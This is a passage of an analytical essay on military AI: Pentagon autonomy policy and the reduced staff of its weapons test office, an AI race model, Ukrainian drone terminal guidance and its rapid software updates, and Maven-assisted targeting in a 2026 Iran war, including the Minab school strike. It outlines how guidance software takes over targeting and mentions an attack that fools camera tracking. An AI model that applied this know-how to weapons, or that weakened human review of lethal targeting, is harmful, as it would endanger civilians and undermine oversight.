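The under secretary for research and engineering, who sets up this board, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development, and oversees its developmental testing. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, the AI office has answered to the same under secretary since August 2025. One official is therefore responsible both for removing barriers to AI and for maintaining several of them. A conscientious person could do both jobs well, but the monthly reports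 measure only the removal of barriers.

### NSPM-11 and the overdue update

Trump signed a broader order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June. He blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. He also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which must then be open to review every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that this could lead to a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

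The update must follow the rest of the memorandum, which contains real safeguards. AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them rigorously. The definition of robustness covers performance outside intended operating conditions. Trump also ordered standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, and plans for a national-security test range if Congress provides the money. The memorandum offers little support for skipping testing, and it outranks any memorandum from a defense secretary.

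Even so, the new directive could be much weaker than the old one without breaking these rules. Controllability, for instance, means being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which is less specific than the old directive's requirement to finish an engagement within an intended time and area. Hegseth could also drop the two senior reviews, which the presidential memorandum does not require. Or he could keep all the old requirements and tighten the definitions, as Tan recommends.

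The 90 days ended on 3 September. In late July, Tan described the update as pending, and there was still no public sign of a new directive in early December. Until one appears, the 2023 version remains the best guide to the department's policy, and any claim that the update has removed that version's safeguards is a prediction.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's January memo also required that, within 180 days, AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in either use, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. In late February 2026 Hegseth declared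 Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work, and Anthropic went to court.

NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies, though agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this as covering companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Trump also wants to prevent companies from disabling or altering AI systems that troops depend on, which is a reasonable concern in wartime. But a supplier may know more than the military about where its model fails, so the military's own testing becomes more important if a contract lets it ignore the supplier's warnings.

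### Why a race might weaken precautions

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman explained how competition can lead sensible people to take dangerous risks. In their mathematical model, teams race to build a very powerful AI, and a failure would be a disaster for everyone. Each team has a capability level and chooses a level of precautions from 0 to 1. Its speed is its capability minus its precautions, and the fastest team wins.

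The winner's level of precautions is the probability that its AI is safe. Winning safely is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival wins safely, a losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity", so losing is as good as winning for a team with an enmity of 0 and as bad as a disaster for a team with an enmity of 1.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The leader chooses precautions of 0.5. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own precautions to just under 0.3, which would give it an average payoff of about 0.3. If it let the leader win, it would get:

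0.5 × (1 − enmity)

With an enmity of 0.4, this is also 0.3, so the second team has nothing to gain by overtaking. With an enmity of 1, it is zero. The second team would then rather take a 70% risk of disaster than lose, so the leader has to speed up as well. It is safe from being overtaken only once its precautions are down to 0.2, because the second team cannot take less than no precautions. The general rule for two teams is:

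leader's precautions = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's precautions | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The main finding is that a smaller lead or greater hostility reduces precautions, even though both teams dread a disaster. The percentages are not forecasts for any real race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, more surprisingly, that teams take greater risks when they know more about each other's capabilities.

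In the January memo, Hegseth wrote that the United States already has a lead in military AI and must build on it. In the model, however, a team with a large lead has room to take more precautions, so a lead is a reason for caution. He could reply that the lead is small or will vanish unless his department hurries, and either may be true, but he would need to show it.

Horowitz objects that militaries want weapons that work. This is not enough by itself, because the teams in the model cut precautions even though they suffer from their own disasters. The objection is much stronger if failure also makes a force more likely to lose, as it would with a drone the enemy can easily fool.

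The model can include this by assuming that testing improves a weapon enough to recover half the speed it takes away. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can then take precautions of 0.4 instead of 0.2. If testing recovered all the lost speed, there would be no reason to skimp on it.

Real weapons programmes probably fall somewhere in between. Testing a drone against jamming makes it better at its job, so a force in a hurry still has reason to do it. Checking whether the same drone might attack a civilian lorry, or alarm a nuclear-armed enemy, protects people whose losses may matter little in the race. Armed forces also fight more than once, and most faulty weapons don't end the contest, so a force can correct its mistakes, unlike the teams in the model. I therefore expect the pressure for speed to cut tests for rare failures and for harm to outsiders more than other tests.

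### The officials' case

Trump argues in NSPM-11 that America's competitors are already deploying autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If he is right, American caution can affect how many of the world's autonomous weapons fail, but it cannot make them all safe. Hegseth's second argument is that buying weapons slowly is also dangerous. In a November 2025 speech he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Acquisition risk is the chance that a programme wastes money or delivers something flawed. Operational risk is the chance that troops fail or die in combat, for instance because the weapon they need is still in development.

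Drones are the best example of the risk of delay, because a base with no defence against them today is not protected by an excellent one that arrives in five years. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). But a flaw that testers miss also becomes an operational risk as soon as troops depend on the weapon, as it did at Dhahran.

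The third argument is that forces learn about a system by using it. Hegseth wants operators to try AI systems in continuous field experiments, send back comments within days and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Kessel Run's repairs during the Kabul evacuation and the experience of Ukraine's drone makers support this argument. Frequent use reveals common faults quickly, but it is worse at revealing rare faults and those that appear only when a capable enemy sets out to cause them. Every update can also introduce a new fault.

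Faster development and better testing can also go together. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers earlier, test in short, repeated rounds and keep asking users for feedback. The department agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had not carried out any of them, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of Congress's armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

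The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would put the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent reports that the team setting it up must send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October. Congress must authorise such a command, but the team's leaders wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned weapons. The milestones Vincent describes cover robotics careers, new powers and the choice of commander, but not testing. A single headquarters could still help with safety if it were given that job, for example by collecting fault reports from every service.

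### What has happened to the people who check

The clearest evidence of weaker safeguards predates the 2026 orders. In May 2025, Hegseth cut back the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The armed services run their own tests, while this office approves many of the test plans and assesses the results. Under Directive 3000.09, it also oversees the standards for operational tests of autonomous weapons.

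Hegseth said the office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and he expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Of its 126 civilian posts, 106 were filled at the time. The following figures come from Defense News and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit of the cuts.

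| | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Weapons programmes under oversight | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |
| Programmes per post | about 2 | nearly 4, with 45 posts |

The office dropped some programmes because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because it decided that they no longer needed oversight, so staff cuts alone do not explain the shorter list. Even with fewer programmes overall, each post now covers almost twice as many as before. Staff told GAO that they had to oversee weapons in fields they did not know well. Defense News reports particular gaps in electronic warfare, and these are worrying for weapons meant to withstand jamming. The end of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

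Fast-track programmes get the least attention. The Pentagon's "middle tier of acquisition" lets the services field new weapons quickly by skipping some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 of these programmes, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of them. Its staff worried that the services might use the fast track to avoid tests required by law. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing whichever route a weapon takes, but the services can more easily ignore that requirement when nobody independent is checking.

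The department's programme for responsible AI is also short of staff, with three of its ten authorised posts filled by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. GAO found that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan remained unfinished in April, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). Most of the four years of delay came before the January memo, but the memo added to the work because a department that adopts AI faster has more systems to check.

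These figures show a loss of independent oversight, but not that testers have skipped a particular test on an autonomous weapon or that a weapon has failed as a result. Staff told GAO that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. That is an informed prediction, and Defense News notes that the audit identified no confirmed case. The figures cover every kind of weapon, without a separate count of the autonomous ones affected.

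Congress has pushed back against the cuts by requiring Hegseth, in its defence law for fiscal 2026, to request enough money for the test office to do its duties. Lawmakers separately asked for a report on how the cuts had affected testing, but the office missed the deadline and had still not delivered the report in May 2026. By the end of July, according to the letter from members of the armed services committees, the department had also removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. Those reports showed the public which weapons had performed badly in tests, so outsiders will now find it harder to learn whether the staff's prediction has come true.

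## Ukraine: autonomous drones revised in weeks

Two American systems show how slow revision can leave equipment vulnerable to jamming. Russian jamming cut the accuracy of Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, from 70% to 6% during Ukraine's 2023 offensive, according to Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) in *Mapping the MilTech War*. Skydio's X2 reconnaissance drone used fixed radio frequencies because it followed US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming. It struggled in Ukraine from 2022, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Skydio's staff then visited the country more than 30 times in two years, and the next model, the X10D, can resist jamming and navigate without GPS.

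More careful testing against the old requirements would not have saved the X2, because those requirements were written for a weaker enemy. This is the strongest argument for developing weapons quickly, and Ukraine's own drone makers have acted on it more than anyone else.

### Why jamming led to drones that guide themselves

Most of Ukraine's attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small and cheap aircraft that a pilot steers into a target by watching live video. The pilot needs one radio link for commands and another for the video, and a jammer blocks both with radio noise. Early in the war, Russian jammers filled trucks. By the end of 2023, some weighed as little as a kilogram, so vehicles and soldiers could carry their own.

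These small jammers typically protect a circle of 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control just before the drone hits. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with its drones.

One solution is to connect the drone to its pilot with a thin fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can affect. Ukraine experimented with such drones in 2022 but had trouble producing enough of them, and Russia began making them in large numbers in late 2024. The cable keeps a person in control until impact, but it makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to fly. Most Russian models have a range of 10 to 25 kilometres.

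The other solution is terminal guidance, software that flies the last stretch without the pilot. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated its version to CSIS:

1. The pilot flies towards the target and finds it on a magnified part of the screen.
2. The pilot flips a switch, and the software puts a red square around the target.
3. One algorithm follows the target as it moves while another flies the drone. A neural network keeps correcting the target's outline.
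4. The drone continues to the target even if it loses contact with the pilot.

The equipment is a camera and a small computer, which together cost $50 to $100. Simpler products follow a patch of contrast in the picture. More advanced ones recognise types of object, which helps when smoke or trees hide part of the target.

A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds, so the software may replace the pilot only briefly. Because the pilot has already chosen the target, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09's definition. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard says that what exists is "task-level autonomy".

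Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, about a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. Ten drones reportedly cut their radio links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them without a human deciding to attack. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the claim.

### From a soldier's video to a new version

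*Inside Ukraine's Battlefield Innovation Loop* (Buchatskiy and Honcharuk, 2026) describes the revision cycle as it stood in May 2026. A platoon commander films a 15-second video of a fault and sends it to the manufacturer over Signal, a messaging app. In ideal conditions, a software patch or a modified part arrives within days. Some companies send engineers to fix faults at the front. Army units also run their own workshops, which build prototypes and pass the successful ones to companies for mass production.

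Some changes take longer. ZIR System, another Ukrainian company, sells a target-detection module that takes several weeks to a month to fit to a new type of drone, because each type needs manual adjustment. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk also criticise companies, mostly suppliers to Western governments, for locking their production batches for months and releasing software only after their own quality checks. Some of that delay comes from poor contact with users, but some of it is testing, and a company that cuts testing will release more faults along with its fixes.

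Fast development can still happen in stages. The Fourth Law first supplied a small batch of its TFL-1 module to one sceptical front-line unit, so a serious fault would have affected only a few drones. The module worked, and the unit ordered 30 more. By late 2025 the defence ministry had certified it and about 20 brigades were using it, according to Velhan in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, a summary of reporting by Le Monde.

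A crew that misses with an FPV drone has usually lost only an inexpensive machine and can launch another, whereas a Patriot crew that fires at the wrong aircraft cannot undo the mistake.

### How much the guidance helps

Several Ukrainian soldiers and companies told CSIS in interviews that terminal guidance raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. This is the usual claim, and the other figures come from smaller samples or from manufacturers.

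| Origin of the figure | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates by soldiers and companies | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Estimate for highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | not given |
| Trial launches of the TFL-1 | not given | 10 out of 10 |
| First combat strikes with the TFL-1 by the Nemesis brigade | not given | about 10 out of 20 |
| Sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, an American-made drone | not given | over 70% |

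Luck is unlikely to explain the difference between the two TFL-1 results. If the module's true success rate were one half, ten hits in a row would happen in only about one in a thousand sets of ten strikes (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). Combat was probably harder than the trial. Ten hits in twenty strikes is also a very small sample, consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

The benefit also depends on the pilot. A hit rate of 75% would be five times the rate of a pilot who hits 15% of the time, but only one and a half times that of an expert who already hits half the time. According to Litnarovych, the manufacturer claims an improvement of two to four times. A "hit" can mean landing within a reasonable distance, so a drone may strike a tank without destroying it.

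Even 50% is much better than 15%, so the guidance very likely helps a lot. I am much less sure of the size of the improvement, because nobody has published a controlled comparison of similar pilots attacking similar targets with and without the module.

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. According to Breaking Defense, Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted at least half of its 2025 drone purchases, or about a million drones, to have AI guidance. By July 2026, soldiers could order one guided model with the reward points they earn for successful strikes (DroneXL, 2026).

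The technology has also spread to larger drones. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets, American-made loitering munitions with a range of over 200 kilometres, against targets in Russia in the three months before September 2026. A defence source quoted in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) said most of those strikes used AI guidance. The Hornet's software can detect and engage targets by itself, but the source did not say whether a person approved each target. By June, interceptor drones had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Russia's Shahed-type attack drones, according to a New York Times report reproduced by JL (2026).

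Successful strikes by Ukrainian drones of all kinds nearly doubled, from 105,800 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June, according to defence ministry figures in the Kyiv Independent (2026). The American think tank CFR (2026) attributes Ukraine's recapture of 78 square miles in five days that February largely to its expanded use of drones. But Ukraine also spent twice as much on drones in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, so it is unclear from these totals how much the guidance contributed.

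### What the front line does not test

Rare faults can escape notice even in heavy combat use. Suppose one makes a drone attack the wrong object once in 10,000 flights. The Bumblebee had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025, as DroneXL (2026) reported. The chance that 1,000 flights would reveal the fault even once is:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095, or about 10%

Over 10,000 flights, the chance rises to 63%. But each software update restarts the count of flights. If a manufacturer changed the software every week, 10,000 flights over three months would give each version only about 770, and the chance of catching the fault in any one version would fall to about 7%. An army that launched a million such drones a year would attack the wrong object about 100 times.

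Somebody also has to notice a mistake before it can be fixed. An attack drone destroys itself, and one that has lost its radio link may leave no video or operator's log. Small Wars Journal warns that this would make it hard to review a fully autonomous attack or establish who was responsible for it. After one Bumblebee lost its signal and hit a warehouse on its own, a second drone filmed the explosion, but it remained unclear whether the strike had harmed any soldiers, according to the New York Times text in the AI Incident Database.

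Mistakes that harm civilians or friendly troops are especially easy to miss. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 819,737 video-confirmed strikes in 2025, but that count leaves out misses and doesn't show how often guidance software chose or followed the wrong target. The reward points encourage units to document successes. Andriy Dovbenko, a Ukrainian defence-industry expert, complained that the points give no credit for lives saved (Army Technology). Manufacturers also have reasons to keep failures private, and some refused to share technical data with Kostiuk and colleagues, partly because of wartime secrecy rules.

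There is some reason to worry about misidentification. An engineer working with the TFL-1 said that recognising soldiers on foot reliably was "extremely difficult" without advanced optics. ZIR's list of recognisable targets includes infantry, civilian cars and minivans. Soldiers may well be using those cars and minivans, but a vehicle's shape doesn't reveal who is inside. As long as a pilot chooses each target, the pilot can judge that. The remaining danger is that something changes in the last 11 seconds, for example if a soldier raises his hands to surrender, and a drone that has lost its link can't be called off.

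The front line tests software against deliberate deception better than most test ranges do. Both armies use inflatable tanks and fake guns, and Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their software on new examples. But this only prepares the software for tricks the enemy has already used. *FlyTrap* (2025) presents a physical attack that deceives camera-based tracking systems into coming too close to their target. An enemy with a trick like that might save it for an important battle.

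Software can also become too closely adapted to one place. Kostiuk and colleagues note that teams tune guidance modules to particular drones and cannot swap them in the field. They warn that tactical lessons can go out of date within weeks, and that a future war is unlikely to have the same terrain, climate or countermeasures.

### Legal review of a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For example, a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians might fail the review. Ukraine and Russia have joined the treaty. The United States has not, but it has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974.

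The article sets no procedure and no threshold for how much an existing weapon must change before it counts as new. This matters little for a rifle, but The Fourth Law plans to add automatic target selection to the guidance it already sells, and such software could let a drone pick its own targets instead of leaving every choice to the pilot. The drone might look the same, but the legal question would change because software, rather than the pilot, would have to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

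Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, explain that frequent updates strain the review process because testing an AI model can take longer than building the next one, and a small change in training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect. If a review takes eight weeks and a new version appears every two, the reviewers approve software that is already four versions old. A fault they find may also be present in every version built since.

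Wood and Hamilton would keep the reviews but run them alongside development, with armed forces placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies. An engineer could then learn that a planned feature would cause legal trouble before building anything that depends on it. But companies would decide whether to ask for advice, and those with the most to hide might not. Advisers also can't make the tests themselves much faster. Wood and Hamilton accept that their proposal would not solve every problem.

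Reviewers could save more time by sorting updates according to what they change. A patch that moves a radio to another frequency does not affect which objects the drone attacks, so a short automated check might be enough. A model retrained to recognise new targets needs realistic tests, and a version that selects targets without a pilot needs a full review. Ukraine's manufacturers already make this sorting easier by keeping target recognition, navigation and other functions in separate modules. But changes sometimes interact, so somebody independent would still have to check that an update classed as minor really was.

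### Using the same methods in a tense peace

Ukraine can justify accepting faulty drones because waiting also kills people. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press (2026) that Ukraine must make decisions faster than its enemy, and that AI already helps it hold territory and reduces the risks to its soldiers. A country at peace gains much less from fielding a drone a month earlier. A mistake could also do it far more harm, because a drone that wrongly attacks a foreign patrol boat might start a war. Ukraine faces some danger of escalation too, since its Hornets strike inside nuclear-armed Russia, but it is already fighting a war that Russia started.

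A peacetime force also lacks an enemy whose daily actions reveal what no longer works. It can recreate part of this on a test range. In 2024 the American company Shield AI tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone in Ukraine against seven powerful jammers running at once. Ukrainian forces waited until it had passed before flying it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it located an air-defence battery for a rocket strike. Other forces could also test their drones against jammers before using them in combat, though their own jammers may not resemble the ones they eventually face.

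Buyers should be careful with the label "tested in Ukraine". Buchatskiy and Honcharuk point out that it can describe a drone that front-line units improved over many months, or one that flew once in a field outside Lviv. They also doubt that all of Ukraine's methods would work in the Pacific. Small FPV drones could not cover the distances, and China could match the United States in innovation and outproduce it, whereas Russia has been slower to adapt than Ukraine.

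That makes the ability to update weapons quickly worth building before a war, even if there is little reason to use it at full speed in peacetime. Armed forces can set up direct contact between soldiers and engineers, buy software they can replace in parts and practise sending out emergency fixes. They also have time for slow tests that Ukraine can't wait for. The Hornet's manufacturer demonstrated the drone at a US Marine exercise in California in July 2026, and its use in Ukraine gives the Marines evidence of how it copes with Russian jamming. The Marines would still need to find out how it behaves around fishing boats, neutral ships and an opponent who has not yet fired.

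## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, seven weeks after Hegseth told the Pentagon in a memo to adopt AI faster. American officers picked targets with help from the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system and not an autonomous weapon, so a person has to approve each strike.

The war is still relevant to the speed of decisions, because Maven speeds up the process in which a person is supposed to catch mistakes. It is much weaker evidence about hurried development, because the Pentagon started Project Maven, the programme behind the system, in 2017, nine years before the war.

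### How Maven turns data into a strike

Project Maven began with a shortage of analysts. American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more video than anyone could watch, so the Pentagon wanted software to look through it first. The data company Palantir later developed this into a much broader system. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describe how it handles a possible target:

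1. The system puts satellite pictures, drone video, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data on one map. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision software looks for possible targets in the pictures, labels them and draws a yellow box around each one.
3. An analyst reviews the labels.
4. A language model can sort targets into lists, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance.
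5. An officer selects a target. The system then ranks the aircraft or other units that could attack it, and the officer compares how long each would take, how far it must travel and how much fuel it needs.
6. The officer orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.
7. The system goes through the damage reports and produces a new list of targets within minutes.

The officer who orders a strike sees Maven's map, which can include friendly forces and civilians, along with a labelled target and a ranked set of ways to attack it. Officers previously had to move this information between eight or nine separate systems, so Maven saves them a lot of tedious work. But the label on a building is only as accurate as the information behind it, and the display can make old information look as reliable as new information.

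CSIS notes press reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude through Maven in the Iran war, despite its dispute with the company. An anonymous intelligence official told Katrina Manson, author of a book on Project Maven, that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster.

Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Maven has improved a great deal since then, so the gap may have closed, but the 2024 figures show why the analyst's review matters.

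### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before the system existed. By 5 March the total had passed 2,000, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Klare reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. These counts average about one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every four minutes over the 38 days.

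These are rates of attack, and the time available for review also depends on how many people share the work. That number is not public. Suppose each reviewer works 12 hours a day and does nothing but check targets, and one person checks each target:

review time per target = reviewers × 12 hours ÷ targets per day

With 20 reviewers on the first day, this gives 20 × 720 minutes ÷ 1,000, or about 14 minutes.

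| Reviewers | First day (1,000 targets) | Average over 38 days (342 a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 100 | 1 hour 12 minutes | 3 hours 30 minutes |
| 2,000 | 24 hours | 70 hours |

The rows for 20 and 2,000 people are based on a real comparison. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people. The first row shows what would happen if a single commander had to approve everything.

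The results are only illustrative. If two people had to check each target separately, the time for each check would halve. More importantly, the opening strikes used preselected lists, according to a July letter to Hegseth from Senator Tim Kaine's office (2026), so planners could have checked those targets weeks or even years earlier. Some targets also take longer to check than others. An office in a crowded street might need a day, while an air-defence radar in the desert might need only a glance.

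Maven could in principle give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. At that ratio, a target that takes 100 minutes gets three minutes of analysis. If software cuts the data gathering from 97 minutes to seven, the analyst can spend 93 minutes analysing that target, or process ten targets in the same 100 minutes with three minutes of analysis for each, as before.

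The strike figures suggest that American commanders mostly wanted more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official who studies military technology at the Carnegie Endowment, likewise believes that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

Hitting more targets sooner has military value. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, said AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". A missile launcher destroyed on the first day can't fire on the second, so early strikes presumably saved the lives of Americans and others in the region. The benefits seem to have shrunk as the war went on. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that his forces had mostly run out of listed targets. Faster targeting also uses up missiles faster without speeding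 up their production, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the war exposed the need for better planning around munitions stocks.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood next to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

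There is no final count of the dead. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. But AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives 168 as the state media's figure for everyone killed. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran cited more than 168 deaths in March (UN News, 2026) and more than 150, including about 120 children, by September (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). O'Connor gives 156 dead, 120 of them children. Most of the dead were children in every count that lists them separately.

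The building had once belonged to the military base but had become a school long before the war. Kaine's letter says that the Pentagon allegedly relied on outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information that still identified the building as military, and that the school was on a list of verified targets. One analyst reportedly questioned that assessment as early as 2019, which would have given the Pentagon about seven years to correct it.

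Trump told reporters on 7 March that Iran had bombed the school. According to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat said the next day that it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. Iran is not known to have Tomahawks. On 11 March the New York Times reported that American investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

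CNN's sources later said that the military's databases contained warnings that the information on some Iranian targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the warnings as repeated.

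In September the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime because it was an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or spillover from the attack on the compound. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's view that American forces acted with recklessness, "beyond mere negligence". On this view, they meant to hit the building and had not properly checked what it was, which is different from knowing it was a school. The White House and State Department rejected the findings, and the report is not legally binding.

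The Pentagon's investigation has moved slowly. Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its damage assessment, which indicated American responsibility. It did not order the usual third stage, a full review of the intelligence. An official told CNN that an independent investigation had replaced that review. The investigator submitted findings to CENTCOM in April, but CENTCOM wanted to investigate further because the failures went back years. The Pentagon had not published any findings by late November.

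Meanwhile, CENTCOM allowed only a handful of officers to see what investigators had learned from interviews, according to CNN's sources. Officers who were still choosing targets in Iran could have used that information. Although the American campaign was faster than any before it, the military learned from the campaign's worst known mistake far more slowly than Ukraine's drone makers learn from their mistakes.

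### Whether AI or haste was to blame

The evidence that AI contributed to the strike on the school is mixed. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and blamed "human error in wartime". Later that month, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found no confirmation that AI had any role. But Klare describes a preliminary CENTCOM assessment that the school had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. O'Connor also mentions press reports that blame over-reliance on AI, old data and ignored warnings.

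These accounts are compatible if software compiled the list from a database that was already wrong. A clerk working by hand from the same database would have included the school too. AI may still have contributed by increasing the number of targets, because officers preparing a thousand have more warnings to resolve than officers preparing a hundred. This is plausible, but no published finding establishes it.

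The case against haste is stronger, although it depends on anonymous sources. If they are right, commanders skipped a safeguard because they were in a hurry, as critics of fast decisions predict. The hurry was avoidable because the United States, unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, chose when to attack. It could have checked the old entries first or left them off the opening target list.

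The UN mission called the school "clearly identifiable", so a reviewer with a recent picture might have recognised it within minutes. Even the 14 minutes in the 20-person example could have been enough. But a reviewer with only the old database entry would have learned nothing more by rereading it for a whole day.

The military mainly defends its use of AI by saying that people stay in charge. "Humans will always make final decisions," Cooper said, about what to shoot and when. This is probably true, and probably was at Minab. But Nilza Amaral of Chatham House warned that approval could become a formality because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much, and witnesses at a Washington hearing in September warned that targeting may outpace human checking (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). CNN's account points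 to a different problem, because the commanders overrode a warning that was already in their databases.

Gaza provides a better example of hasty approval. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as suspected militants. One intelligence officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was male, although the army's own checks had found the system wrong in about 10% of cases. At that pace, one person could clear 1,000 names in under six hours. If the check caught none of the errors, about 100 of those people would be wrongly marked. The Israeli military says such systems are "merely tools for analysts". The 20-second figure comes from an insider's account, while the review times for Iran depend on assumed staff numbers, so comparing them can't show which force checked more carefully.

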